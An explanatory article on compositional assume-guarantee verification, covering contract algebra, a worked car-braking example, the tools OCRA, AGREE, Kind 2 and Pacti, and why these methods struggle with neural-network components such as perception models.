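# Compositional verification of systems with learned components: the tools that exist, where they fall short and what is missing

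## What does it mean to verify a design part by part?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets its designers' requirements. Compositional verification does this part by part. Engineers prove a separate statement about each component, then prove that these statements together imply the requirement on the whole system. The approach dates from the early 1980s and developed around conventional software and digital hardware, where a programmer or circuit designer has written down what every part does.

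Many systems now also contain a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from data, usually by training a neural network. Examples include a camera network that estimates the distance to the car ahead, a neural controller that steers a drone, and an agent that runs on a language model. Few existing tools for compositional verification can handle such parts. But the logic of the method does not depend on how the parts were built, and it is easier to learn on a simple design first.

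### The question and its three inputs

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes verification as a procedure with three inputs: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and a property Φ that S must have when it runs in E. The output is yes or no. A "no" usually comes with a counterexample, a run of the system that violates Φ, and some tools attach a proof to a "yes".

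The answer is about the models, so whether it holds in reality depends heavily on E. Engineers usually design E to permit everything the real surroundings can do, along with some things they cannot. A "yes" then also holds in reality, but a "no" may be a false alarm caused by behavior that the real surroundings cannot produce.

Engineers can ask this question about the whole system at once, ignoring its division into components. This is called monolithic verification, and its difficulty is that the number of joint states can grow exponentially with the number of components. Suppose a system has three components, each with 1,000 possible states. A joint state combines one state from each component, so there can be up to 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000, or a billion, joint states. A fourth component of the same size raises the maximum to a trillion. At a million joint states a second, a model checker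 (a program that explores a system's states exhaustively) would need about 17 minutes to explore the maximum for three components, 12 days for four and 32 years for five.

Researchers call this state explosion. In *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods*, Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) describe it as the main practical limitation on model checking. For many useful logics, the computation needed for a check grows only in proportion to the number of joint states, but that number can grow exponentially with the number of components. Not every combination of component states is reachable. Compressed representations of large sets of states have also pushed the limit back a long way, but they have not removed it.

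Taken separately, the same three components have 3,000 states in total. But verifying a design this way requires true statements about the components that are strong enough to imply the requirement. Namjoshi and Trefler concede that finding these statements can be difficult.

### Components and contracts

No component works properly in every setting. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) gives the example of a logic circuit, which can't be expected to produce a correct output if the voltage on an input line is halfway between those for 0 and 1. A useful statement about a component must therefore cover both its surroundings and the component itself. A contract does this by pairing an assumption A about the surroundings with a guarantee G about the component. *Contracts for system design* (Benveniste, Nickovic and colleagues, 2018) gives a unified treatment of the theory.

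The definitions below follow *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023). A behaviour is a complete history of the values of all the variables in question. A component is the set of behaviours it can display, and a property is the set of behaviours that meet some criterion. A component satisfies a property when all its behaviours are in the property's set. Connecting two components means intersecting their sets, since the pair can do only what both allow.

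An environment for the contract (A, G) is anything that satisfies A. An implementation is a component that satisfies G when it runs in any such environment. The contract doesn't restrict the component's behavior where A doesn't hold, so two contracts can have different guarantees for those cases and still have the same implementations. Theorists remove this ambiguity by replacing G with "A implies G", a step they call saturation. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) develops a machine-checked version of the theory, in which saturation also leaves a contract's implementations and environments unchanged.

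One contract refines another when its assumptions are no stronger and its guarantees are no weaker. For example, if a distance sensor's contract guarantees an error of at most 5 m in clear weather, a contract that guarantees at most 3 m in any weather refines it. A contract that guarantees at most 3 m in clear weather by daylight does not, because it also assumes daylight, and a system that relied on the first contract at night would have no guarantee under the new one.

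Composition computes the contract of two connected components from their separate contracts (A₁, G₁) and (A₂, G₂). With ⇒ for "implies", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the composed contract (A, G) is:

G = (A₁ ⇒ G₁) ∧ (A₂ ⇒ G₂)

A = (A₁ ∧ A₂) ∨ ¬G

The first formula means that each component meets its guarantee whenever its own assumption holds. The second means that the surroundings must make both assumptions true, except in behaviours where G is false.

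That exception follows from the purpose of composition. Incer and colleagues require that any permitted environment of the pair, joined with a correct first component, be a proper environment for the second, and vice versa. So the environment has to secure A₂ only in behaviours that a correct first component allows, and A₁ only in behaviours that a correct second component allows. Two correct components never produce a behaviour in which G is false, so the environment doesn't have to rule it out. The guarantee of one component can therefore discharge the assumption of the other, and the system no longer needs the outside world to meet that assumption. According to *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026), the composed contract is the strongest one that a system satisfies when each component meets its own contract.

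### A braking example

A car travels at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. It can brake at 8 m/s², so it needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 m to stop. An estimator supplies the distance to the obstacle every 0.1 s, in which time the car covers 2 m, and a controller applies full braking as soon as an estimate is 32 m or less. For simplicity the brakes act without delay. Three contracts describe the parts:

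| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Distance estimator | The sensor has a clear view of the obstacle | Each estimate is within e metres of the true distance |
| Controller | An estimate arrives every 0.1 s | Full braking starts at the first estimate of 32 m or less |
| Brakes | The road is dry and the speed is 20 m/s | The car stops within 25 m of the command |

The car brakes latest when the estimator overestimates the distance. At the last check before braking, the estimate was above 32 m, so the true distance was more than 32 − e metres. The car then covers another 2 m before the next check, so it starts to brake with more than 30 − e metres left. The same bound holds if the very first check triggers the brakes, as long as the car starts more than 32 m away. The car needs 25 m, so the design is safe for every e up to 5.

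At e = 6 the bound is 24 m and the proof fails. The contract now permits a crash. At a true distance of 26.1 m the estimator can report 32.1 m, so the car drives on, brakes at 24.1 m and hits the obstacle at about 3.8 m/s. Not every such car crashes, since one whose estimator always underestimates the distance would brake early.

The composition formulas give the same verdict. Treat the controller and brakes as one braking unit, and write V for "clear view", R for the road conditions (dry surface, stationary obstacle, 20 m/s, a start from more than 32 m), H for "every estimate is within 5 m" and N for "the car stops short". The estimator has the contract (V, H) and the braking unit has (H ∧ R, N). The system should meet (V ∧ R, N), which does not mention the estimate at all. Composition yields:

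G = (V ⇒ H) ∧ (H ∧ R ⇒ N)

A = (V ∧ H ∧ R) ∨ ¬G

If V, R and H all hold, the first half of A is true. If V and R hold but H fails, then V ⇒ H is false, so G is false and the second half of A is true. A therefore holds whenever V and R do. If G also holds, it implies H, and therefore N, so the composed contract refines the one the system needs. This would change if the estimator guaranteed only an error of at most 6 m. An error of 5.5 m would then violate the braking unit's assumption without any component breaking its contract. G would be true and A false, so a clear view and a dry road would no longer be enough to guarantee A.

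This argument doesn't depend on how the estimator works. A manufacturer can replace a radar with a camera, or retrain the camera's network every month, and the proof about the whole car still holds as long as the new estimator meets the same contract or one that refines it. Incer and colleagues state the general rule that refining one contract in a composition refines the result. In *ScenicProver*, Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) divide an emergency-braking system along nearly the same lines, into perception, control and actuation. They point out that any change to a system invalidates earlier tests of the whole, but when each component is verified separately, engineers need to recheck only the one that changed. They think this matters most for learned components because those change so often.

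Engineers can also run the calculation backwards. Given the requirement on the car and a contract for the braking unit, they can derive the loosest contract for a missing estimator that is enough to guarantee the car meets its requirement. Here, that contract allows an error of at most 5 m. Contract theorists call this operation the quotient. A purchasing department can send the resulting contract to a supplier as an exact specification.

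### Checking the design and checking the parts

The braking proof involves two separate checks. Checking the design means determining whether the parts' contracts together imply the system's contract, and the inequality 30 − e ≥ 25 is enough to settle this. Checking the implementation means determining whether the actual estimator stays within 5 m, the controller's code brakes at 32 m, and the real brakes stop the car in 25 m.

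Cimatti and Tonetta (2014), in *Contracts-refinement proof system for component-based embedded systems*, divide the design check into two kinds of proof obligation. First, the contracts of the parts, together with the wiring between them, must imply the contract of the whole. Second, for each part, the assumption of the whole and the contracts of the other parts must imply that part's assumption. Without the second obligation, a designer could pass the check by writing an assumption that excludes every difficult road, because a contract read only as "if A, then G" is true of any estimator whose assumption never holds. Cimatti and Tonetta consider an architecture wrong if any part's environment can violate that part's assumption.

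Their example is a wheel-braking system from guidelines on aircraft safety assessment. It has two redundant control channels, a switch that selects between them and a hydraulic unit. The brakes must respond to the pedal within 10 time units, assuming that two redundant pedal signals always agree and that there is never more than one fault. The design check exposed gaps in an earlier formalisation of the same system. This check can be done before the parts exist or anyone has described how they behave inside, and its result holds for every set of parts that meets the contracts. A company can therefore build one component itself and order the other from a supplier, knowing in advance that the two will work together if each meets its contract.

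Mistakes at the design stage can be subtle. Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026), in *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, adapt an emergency-braking design in which a supervisor switches the car between moving, slowing and stopping according to two traffic signals, "urgent" and "warning". The supervisor must guarantee that the car moves infinitely often, which the vehicle's contract assumes. The earlier version of the design assumed that each signal would be off infinitely often. Under that assumption, the signals could alternate forever with one always on, and the car would never move. Narter and colleagues instead assume that both signals are off at the same time infinitely often.

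A design can pass even if its parts don't meet their contracts. If the estimator is off by 9 m at dusk with a clear view of the obstacle, the contracts still add up, but the car crashes. The implementation check also differs for each part. Engineers may be able to prove that a few lines of controller code meet their contract, and they can test brakes on a track. For sensors, they may have to combine testing with a manufacturer's specification, and the result may be a probability that the contract holds.

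### When two parts rely on each other

In the braking example, the argument runs one way, from estimator to controller to brakes. In real designs, components often depend on each other. Suppose the estimator is accurate only up to 20 m/s because of motion blur, and the controller permits higher speeds whenever the estimate shows an open road. The estimator's contract then assumes a speed of at most 20 m/s, but the controller stays within that limit only if the estimates are accurate. Can engineers still conclude that both guarantees hold?

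Verifying each component by assuming that the others behave correctly can be circular, and Abadi and Lamport acknowledged in *Composing Specifications* (1993) that such reasoning is not always valid. Their *Conjoining Specifications* gives a small example in which it works for one property and fails for another. One process repeatedly copies the variable d into c, the other copies c into d, and both variables start at 0. The first process guarantees that c is always 0 if d is always 0, and the second guarantees the same with c and d swapped. It follows correctly that both stay at 0. The first process also guarantees that c eventually becomes 1 if d eventually becomes 1, and the second again guarantees the same with c and d swapped. But concluding that both eventually become 1 would be wrong, since they stay at 0 forever.

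"Always 0" is a safety property, so it can fail only at a particular instant. The first process to change its variable would break its guarantee before the other had broken anything, and the contracts forbid that. "Eventually 1" is a liveness property. A process that never reaches 1 doesn't fail at any particular instant, so neither process is the first to break its guarantee.

Abadi and Lamport (1994), in *Open Systems in TLA*, turn this into a definition: if the assumption holds for the first n states of a run, the guarantee must hold for the first n + 1. The extra state allows a proof by induction. With n = 0, each guarantee holds in the first state, whatever the other component does. Each assumption is then true for one state, so each guarantee holds for two, and so on. They credit Misra and Chandy with the first theorem of this type.

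Composing the contracts by formula avoids the fallacy but does not carry out the induction. Write P for the first process's guarantee and Q for the second's, so that the contracts are (Q, P) and (P, Q). The composed guarantee is that P and Q are either both true or both false. The composed assumption is P ∨ Q, so something outside the two processes must still make at least one of them true. This requirement is correct for "eventually 1" but stricter than necessary for "always 0", because the formulas treat each behaviour as a complete whole and cannot use the order of events within it.

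Circular reasoning can also prove liveness. In *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness* (1999), McMillan made the induction over time explicit. Engineers may assume one property up to time t − 1 while proving the other at time t, and every cycle of dependence must contain at least one such delay. He applied this method to a processor design in which instructions wait for one another's results. An instruction that supplies a result always enters the machine at least one step before the instruction that needs it, which breaks the circular dependence. Proving that every instruction eventually finishes required five small model-checking problems, the largest with 20 state variables. Together they took 3.2 seconds on a 233 MHz computer and covered any number of registers and execution units.

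Systems that mix continuous motion with sudden switches have no "next state" while they are moving continuously. *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties* (2024) proves that ordinary contract satisfaction is enough for components in a chain, and gives a counterexample for components in a feedback loop, which need a stronger notion of satisfaction. The contract tool described in *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) avoids the issue because it does not compose two components that feed each other when both components' assumptions depend on the values exchanged.

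The blurred estimator passes the test. Its error bound and the speed limit are both safety properties, and the loop contains a delay, because a command at one check affects the speed only afterwards. If the car starts at 20 m/s or less, the first estimate is within its error bound. The speed is therefore still within the limit at the second check, so the second estimate is also within its error bound. The induction would fail if the estimator's contract allowed it to exceed its error bound for even one check while the speed was still within the limit.

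## Which existing tools check a design from its component contracts?

The braking design could be checked with one inequality, but larger designs need software to keep track of their contracts. Most of the available tools, including OCRA, AGREE, Kind 2 and CHASE, check a design using the architecture and contracts that engineers supply. Pacti instead calculates contracts, either for a whole system from those of its parts or for a part that nobody has designed yet.

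### OCRA and CHESS

OCRA (Othello Contracts Refinement Analysis) comes from Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK), a research institute in Trento, Italy. Its input is a text file that describes a tree of components, with their inputs, outputs, connections and contracts. Engineers write the contracts in Othello, which uses English keywords for linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for describing how values change during a run. In the first example in FBK's manual, *OCRA*, a component guarantees "always (in_data implies in the future out_data)", meaning that an output signal eventually follows every input signal. Othello can also express real-time deadlines and limits on how fast a quantity changes.

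The theorem behind the tool appears in a paper by Cimatti, Dorigatti and Tonetta, in *OCRA*. It turns the two kinds of proof obligation from the previous section into a list of formulas that are all valid if and only if the decomposition is correct. For the braking car, with the estimator, controller and brakes as parts 1, 2 and 3, the procedure is:

1. OCRA turns each part's contract into an implication, Aᵢ ⇒ Gᵢ. It also writes the wiring as a formula W, which states, for example, that the controller's input equals the estimator's output.
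2. It generates one formula for the whole car, whose contract is (A, G): (A₁ ⇒ G₁) ∧ (A₂ ⇒ G₂) ∧ (A₃ ⇒ G₃) ∧ W ⇒ (A ⇒ G).
3. It generates one formula for each part's assumption. For the controller this is A ∧ (A₁ ⇒ G₁) ∧ (A₃ ⇒ G₃) ∧ W ⇒ A₂.
4. A model checker looks for a run that makes the left side of a formula true and the right side false. If it finds one, OCRA prints the run as a counterexample.

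The three braking contracts in the previous section's table would fail this check. The controller assumes that an estimate arrives every 0.1 s, but the estimator guarantees only that its estimates are accurate. An estimator that never sends anything meets that guarantee. The controller's assumption is then false and the car never brakes, so the formulas for the controller and for the whole car each have a counterexample. Engineers would repair the design by having the estimator also guarantee that the first estimate arrives within 0.1 s and each later one within 0.1 s of the one before.

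Like the composition formulas, OCRA's formulas reject some sound circular designs. The two processes that copy each other's variable fail the check even for "always 0". The designer can avoid this by dropping the assumptions and writing the delay into the guarantees. One process then guarantees that c is nonzero only if d was nonzero at an earlier step, and the other guarantees the same with c and d swapped. The model checker carries out the induction over time.

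A passed check gives a stronger guarantee for some contracts than for others. For LTL contracts over discrete steps, the model checker can prove or refute each formula. No algorithm can do this for every contract that involves continuous time, so for these contracts OCRA uses an SMT solver to search for counterexamples among runs of bounded length. An SMT solver is a program that looks for values satisfying a formula mixing logic with arithmetic. If the search finds no counterexample, the design may still contain an error.

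OCRA can also check a part's implementation if someone has described it as a state machine in the input language of a model checker, either nuXmv for discrete time or HyCOMP for continuous time. Engineers who prefer diagrams can use CHESS, an open-source modelling environment hosted by the Eclipse Foundation. *Model-based analysis support for dependable complex systems in CHESS* (Ihirwe, Mazzini and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works. The engineer draws the architecture in a language derived from UML and SysML, two standard notations for software and systems, and attaches contracts to the blocks. CHESS passes the contracts to OCRA and can also have each part's state machine checked against that part's contract.

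Braine-l'Alleud, a Belgian railway station with 32 routes, 12 switches and 4 platforms, is a good test of whether this approach saves time. *Verification of railway interlocking* (Limbrée, Cappart and colleagues, 2016) studies the station's interlocking, the control system that sets the switches and signals so that trains can't collide. The team's earlier method worked for a small station but failed on larger ones because of state explosion, so they split Braine-l'Alleud into left and right halves with 16 routes each.

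Trains can enter a platform from either side, so each half has a lock for every platform. In its contract, the left half guarantees that it gives a train a green signal towards a platform only when its own lock for that platform is on and the right half's is off. The right half's contract is the same with the halves swapped. Both conditions can't hold at once for the same platform, so the two halves can never send trains to it at the same time.

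OCRA took about 7 seconds to check the refinement of four such contracts and 21 seconds to check the models of the two halves against them. Checking the same four contracts on the undivided model took 1,242 seconds, about 45 times as long. When the team removed a safety condition from the model, OCRA produced a run that violated the contract. The speed-up applies only to properties that involve both halves. Limbrée and colleagues checked the other properties, such as that no train derails, within each half without contracts. Checking twelve of these for the right half took 740 seconds, even with the faster of two algorithms.

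### AGREE and Kind 2

The aerospace company Rockwell Collins built AGREE (Assume Guarantee Reasoning Environment) for avionics. AGREE takes a model written in AADL, a standard language for describing the architecture of embedded systems. The contracts resemble programs in Lustre, a language in which every variable is a stream with one value per step. The operator "pre" gives a variable's previous value, so a contract can state that a counter starts at 0 and increases by one at each later step. AGREE translates the model and its contracts into Lustre and calls a model checker. At each level of the architecture, the model checker must prove that the contracts of a component's direct subcomponents imply the component's own contract.

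The usual engine is JKind (Gacek, Backes and colleagues, 2017, *The JKIND Model Checker*), which runs several methods in parallel on top of an SMT solver. One looks for the shortest counterexample. Another, k-induction, proves that a property holds for the first k steps and that whenever it holds for k consecutive steps, it also holds for the next. Others look for additional facts that make the induction succeed. JKind handles only safety properties, so "the car eventually brakes" has to become "the car brakes within n steps". After a proof, it can also list the equations the proof needed, so engineers can see which requirements were not used. In the team's tests, producing this list added 31% to the running time.

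AGREE assumes that the lowest-level contracts hold and leaves the implementation check to other tools. *From Design Contracts to Component Requirements Verification* (Liu, Backes et al., 2016) presents a tool for this check on components built in Simulink, a graphical programming environment widely used in avionics. The tool translates each contract into an observer, a small block that checks whether the component's inputs and outputs satisfy the contract. Simulink Design Verifier, a commercial model checker, then tries to prove that the observer never detects a violation.

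Liu and colleagues tried this on the braking and steering computer of an aircraft. In 1998, a logic disagreement in this computer disabled the normal brakes of an Airbus A320 landing in Ibiza, and the aircraft also lost its alternate brakes. The computer has two channels, each with a command part and a monitoring part that compare results. They built Simulink models of both parts and checked them against the AGREE contracts. The model checker found two kinds of violation that a manual review had missed. One concerned the first step, and the other concerned a parameter that marks the active channel. After corrections, every property passed.

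The second case was an infusion pump that lets patients give themselves limited doses of a painkiller. The checker again found violations, but it left some properties undecided when it reached its 1,200-second limit. AGREE treats integers as unlimited in size and decimals as exact real numbers, whereas the generated code uses fixed-size integers and rounded decimals. A proof in AGREE can therefore miss an error caused by rounding.

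Kind 2 is a model checker that works directly on Lustre programs. Its contract language, CoCoSpec, lets programmers write assumptions and guarantees as comments in the code. Kind 2 can check each part's code against that part's contract, check the whole program at once, or check the top level with the parts replaced by their contracts. The third mode is the design check, but *A Hypergraph-based Formalization of Hierarchical Reactive Modules and a Compositional Verification Method* (Ishii, 2024) found that it has trouble with parts that depend on each other.

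Ishii's example is a loop of digital filters. Each filter assumes that its inputs are valid and within range, and guarantees the same for its outputs. Kind 2 replaces each filter with the statement "if the assumption has held so far, the guarantee holds now". This lets it construct a run in which two filters feed each other bad values from the start. Both assumptions are then false, so neither filter has to meet its guarantee. The real filters never behave like this, so the counterexample is spurious.

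The remedy is to treat the wiring between the filters as a separate component. The wiring may assume the filters' guarantees and must guarantee their assumptions, and a proof rule for circular designs then covers the whole loop. Checking two filters this way took 14.9 seconds, compared with 204 seconds for checking the whole program at once. With three filters, the divided check again took 14.9 seconds, while the whole-program check exceeded its limit of 600 seconds. With 36 filters, the divided check took 15.4 seconds. This is a favourable case because all the filters run the same code, which Kind 2 had to check only once. But the gap was similar for a motor and its controller, which are different components. The divided check took 3.1 seconds and the whole-program check took more than 600.

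CHASE focuses on requirements. Incer and colleagues describe it as combining a front-end formal specification language with back-end checks for correctness, completeness and refinement.

### Pacti: calculating contracts

Early in a design, engineers often want more than a yes or no. They may ask how good the estimator has to be, or what they can guarantee about the car with its existing brakes. Pacti, an open-source Python package, calculates these answers. A Pacti contract lists a component's inputs and outputs, its assumptions (which may involve only inputs) and its guarantees (which may involve both inputs and outputs). Every assumption and guarantee is a linear inequality, such as x + 2y ≤ 6.

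The composition formulas in the previous section give the exact contract of two connected parts, but they produce long expressions with many internal variables, which nobody outside the system can see or control. Pacti removes these variables. It can do so because any system that meets the exact contract also meets a looser one, with stronger assumptions and weaker guarantees.

The braking example shows the steps. Let ε be the error of the last estimate before braking (the estimate minus the true distance), b the distance to the obstacle when braking starts, and s the distance left when the car has stopped, all in metres. We fix a clear view, a dry road and a speed of 20 m/s. To show what happens to assumptions, we also make the brakes' contract require at least 25 m of free road.

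| Component | Input | Output | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimator | none | ε | none | ε ≤ 5 |
| Controller | ε | b | none | b ≥ 30 − ε |
| Brakes | b | s | b ≥ 25 | s ≥ b − 25 |

Pacti composes two contracts at a time. When it composes the controller and the brakes into a braking unit, it eliminates b, which is internal to the unit. The brakes assume b ≥ 25 and the controller guarantees b ≥ 30 − ε, so it is enough for the unit to assume 30 − ε ≥ 25, or ε ≤ 5. Pacti replaces b in the brakes' guarantee with its lowest possible value, 30 − ε, so the unit guarantees s ≥ 5 − ε.

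The estimator's guarantee, ε ≤ 5, then satisfies the remaining assumption and turns s ≥ 5 − ε into s ≥ 0. The car therefore stops before the obstacle or, at worst, just as it reaches it. If the estimator guaranteed only ε ≤ 6, Pacti would report that the guarantee is too weak for the braking unit's assumption. *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Rouquette, Pinto and Incer, 2024) shows Pacti flagging a mismatch of this kind.

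Pacti can also compute the quotient. Given the car's guarantee, s ≥ 0, and the braking unit's contract, it looks for a condition on ε that ensures both the guarantee and the unit's assumption. The result is ε ≤ 5, which matches the bound in the previous section. If worn brakes needed 27 m instead of 25 m, the same calculation would give ε ≤ 3.

Incer and colleagues applied the quotient to a car approaching a crosswalk. The missing part was a pedestrian detector, whose output was p, the share of pedestrians it recognises. At a distance d between 1 and 10, the car had to behave safely with a probability of at least 0.99 × (1 − 0.1d). The controller guaranteed a probability of at least 1.58p − 0.622. From these two bounds, Pacti derived that p must be at least 1.02 − 0.063d and at least 0.6. The detector therefore has to recognise about 96% of pedestrians at a distance of 1, but only 60% beyond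 about 6.7. The controller's bound came from calculations at sampled detection rates, so the accuracy of the derived contract depends on that sample.

Merging combines two contracts for the same component, which different teams may have written. Suppose one team guarantees the estimator's accuracy when the view is clear, and another guarantees an estimate every 0.1 s while the processor stays below 80 °C. The merged contract assumes both conditions and guarantees both results, so it supplies the timing guarantee that the braking design lacked. However, if the processor overheats, the merged contract no longer guarantees accuracy either. A different operation, conjunction, makes each guarantee depend only on its own assumption.

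Rouquette and colleagues used composition and merging to plan a small spacecraft's approach to an asteroid. The craft can point its antenna at Earth, its solar panels at the Sun, its camera at the asteroid or its thrusters along a new course, but only one at a time. They described each task with separate contracts for power, scientific data and navigation, each relating the craft's state at the start of the task to its state at the end. Pacti chained the tasks and merged the three viewpoints, then tested 20,000 combinations of spacecraft capabilities and mission requirements. It found 401 workable combinations for a five-step sequence in just over three minutes. It found 244 for a 20-step sequence, which involved up to 275 inequalities in 125 variables, in just over four minutes.

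This speed depends on keeping everything linear. The car's stopping distance at speed v is v²/16, which isn't linear, so the braking calculation fixed v at 20 m/s. An engineer who wanted to allow any speed up to 20 m/s could replace v²/16 with 1.25v, which is never smaller in that range. The result would be safe but pessimistic, because at 10 m/s it would allow 12.5 m for a stop that takes 6.25 m. Pacti's inequalities also contain no "always" or "eventually", so a person had to work out beforehand that the last estimate before braking is the one that matters. OCRA can express that part of the argument directly.

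Removing internal variables can lose information too. Graebener, Incer and Murray (2025) point out in *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* that the result depends on the order in which engineers compose the parts, because a variable that Pacti has hidden is no longer available later. Their extension of Pacti records which component guarantees produced each system guarantee. When a log shows that the system has broken a guarantee, engineers can check just the few component guarantees behind it to see which component broke its contract.

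### How the tools compare

| Tool | Input | Contract language | What it checks or calculates | Engine | Does it check implementations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCRA, with CHESS | Text file, or diagrams in CHESS | Temporal logic over discrete or continuous time | Refinement | nuXmv and HyCOMP | Yes, if they are state machines |
| AGREE | AADL model | Lustre-like formulas over present and past values | Refinement at each level | JKind or another model checker | Only by export to Simulink Design Verifier |
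| Kind 2 with CoCoSpec | Lustre program | Lustre formulas over present and past values | Refinement | Several proof methods on an SMT solver | Yes, if they are Lustre code |
| Pacti | Python description | Linear inequalities | Refinement, composition, quotient and merging | Variable elimination and linear programming | No |

Some of these tools have been updated more recently than others. FBK's home page for OCRA lists version 2.1.0, from February 2021, as the latest release. Version 2.0.0, released seven months earlier, added support for architectures with a variable number of components, according to FBK's release notes. Version 1.0.0 of CHESS dates from 2020. Ishii's experiments in 2024 used version 1.6.0 of Kind 2, and Pacti's developers were still adding functions in 2025.

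When OCRA appeared in 2013, Cimatti and colleagues wrote that only a few tools supported the formal verification behind contract-based design. More tools now check refinement, but few calculate contracts. Incer and colleagues found in 2023 that OCRA, AGREE and CHASE gave only limited help with computing the contract of a system or of a missing component. Pacti computes both, but only for linear inequalities. All of these tools need someone to supply contracts first, a burden that Cimatti, Demasi and Tonetta, in *Tightening a Contract Refinement*, regard as the trade-off for splitting the proof into small pieces.

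Implementation checks are scarcest for learned components. Those in the table accept state machines, Simulink models and Lustre programs, and none of these tools by itself establishes that a neural network meets its contract. If the car's estimator were a camera network, each tool would assume the 5 m bound and derive its consequences. The crosswalk study likewise uses Pacti to derive the detection rates that the car needs, but doesn't verify that a detector reaches them. Incer and colleagues propose measuring the detector's rates on a test set.

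## Why do these tools fall short when a component is learned?

Researchers described this gap before most of the work on closing it began. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016; first published in 2015) proposed building AI systems with a "componentized architecture". Engineers would establish guarantees about separate modules, such as the one that estimates the state of the world and the one that chooses actions, and combine those guarantees according to how the modules connect. Control engineering already had some results of this kind. Russell and colleagues wrote that the field lacked a formal "algebra" for defining, exploring and ranking richer designs.

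Seshia and colleagues wrote in a 2016 paper, revised in 2017, that theories of compositional design existed for digital circuits and embedded systems but not for AI-based systems. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) found that earlier compositional frameworks for software-controlled machines did not address neural networks. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues still treat combining evidence about components into claims about a whole system as an open scientific problem.

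What learned components make difficult is supplying the contracts and showing that the parts meet them. There are five main causes.

### Nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels

A component that decides whether a camera image shows a pedestrian is hard to specify. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) tries defining a pedestrian as an object that has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected, and is standing up. This leaves out a person in a wheelchair who has lost an arm and whose head is hidden. A program that applied the rule would also need definitions of "leg" and "torso" in terms of pixels, and nobody has those, just as nobody has one for "pedestrian". This is a form of what cognitive scientists call the symbol grounding problem.

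A perfect definition of what a perception network should detect would make the network unnecessary. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) points out that anyone who could extract the number and positions of pedestrians from an image without error would already have solved the original problem. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) adds that networks suit such tasks because they don't need an explicit specification.

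Researchers who verify perception networks have therefore mostly checked properties that need no definition, according to *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019). The usual one is local robustness, meaning the network's output stays the same when the pixels of a given image change slightly. A network passes this check even if it misses a pedestrian in the original image and every slightly altered copy.

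The difficulty comes more from perception than from learning. A network that takes the position of an approaching aircraft and outputs a steering command has inputs with known meanings, so engineers can write its specification as inequalities.

### A network has no parts with known jobs

Compositional methods work well on conventional designs because engineers divided those designs into parts with known functions. McMillan could split his processor proof by instruction, and Limbrée and colleagues could split a railway station at the platform locks. A neural network also has parts, its layers and neurons, but training sets their weights, and nobody has specified what each layer should pass to the next. Engineers therefore usually have to verify the whole network at once, which limits how large a network they can verify.

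Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested how much understanding a model's internal workings helps in proving its accuracy. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to return the largest of K numbers, and proved lower bounds on their accuracy. Running a model on every possible input would establish its accuracy without any such understanding, but the number of inputs grows exponentially with K. The team created 102 proof strategies and applied them to models trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of how the model worked, and a more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds.

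The main obstacle was error with no visible structure. A proof has to allow for the worst such error at each step, and these allowances compound. This happened even on a task that a programmer could solve in one line of code. For larger networks, researchers look for circuits, or subnetworks that drive a particular behaviour. But *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that most search methods are heuristic and don't guarantee that a circuit behaves like the full network, and that even small input changes can break the match.

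### Nobody can list everything on the road

Designers of conventional software know how the machine it runs on behaves, whereas designers of AI systems only partly know the environment the system will operate in. Russell and colleagues considered this perhaps the most salient difference between the two. In one fatal crash, the camera of a partially self-driving car failed to distinguish a white truck from the bright sky behind it. Girard-Satabin and colleagues note that a human test designer would struggle to think of this case, because it combines particular light with a particular traffic situation.

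Such cases fall under a contract's assumption. The distance estimator in the braking example assumes "a clear view of the obstacle". Nothing blocked the camera's view of the truck, so an engineer could reasonably have said the assumption held. The assumption could have excluded this case only if someone had thought of it beforehand.

Seshia and colleagues expect the usual remedy, a deliberately permissive model of the environment, to produce too many false alarms to be useful in city traffic. If the model lets other drivers do anything, one of them can always swerve into the car. Similarly, a verifier that permits every combination of pixel values must cover vast numbers of pictures that no camera would ever take, and it will rarely prove anything useful about a large perception network.

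### Test results are percentages, but contracts are true or false

Suppose tests show that 99.9% of the estimator's readings are within 5 m of the true distance. The braking contract requires this of every reading. At ten readings a second, if errors were independent, the chance that all 600 readings in a minute were within the limit would be about 55%. But errors are unlikely to be independent, since a network that misjudges a truck in one image will probably misjudge it in the next. Fewer minutes may then contain an error, but the errors will come in long runs, which are more dangerous for a car deciding when to brake. The 99.9% figure doesn't show whether errors are scattered or come in runs.

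Seshia and colleagues traced part of this mismatch to how the two fields state their goals. Formal methods typically use specifications that are true or false, while machine learning uses costs and rewards. One way to connect them, used by Vin and colleagues, is to check whether each run of the system satisfies the contract and calculate the probability that a run does. But a run also satisfies a contract if its assumption fails. If the contract assumes that the camera has a clear view, which happens in only 10% of runs, and the estimator is wrong in half of those, the contract still holds in 95% of runs. Engineers therefore also need to know how often the assumption held.

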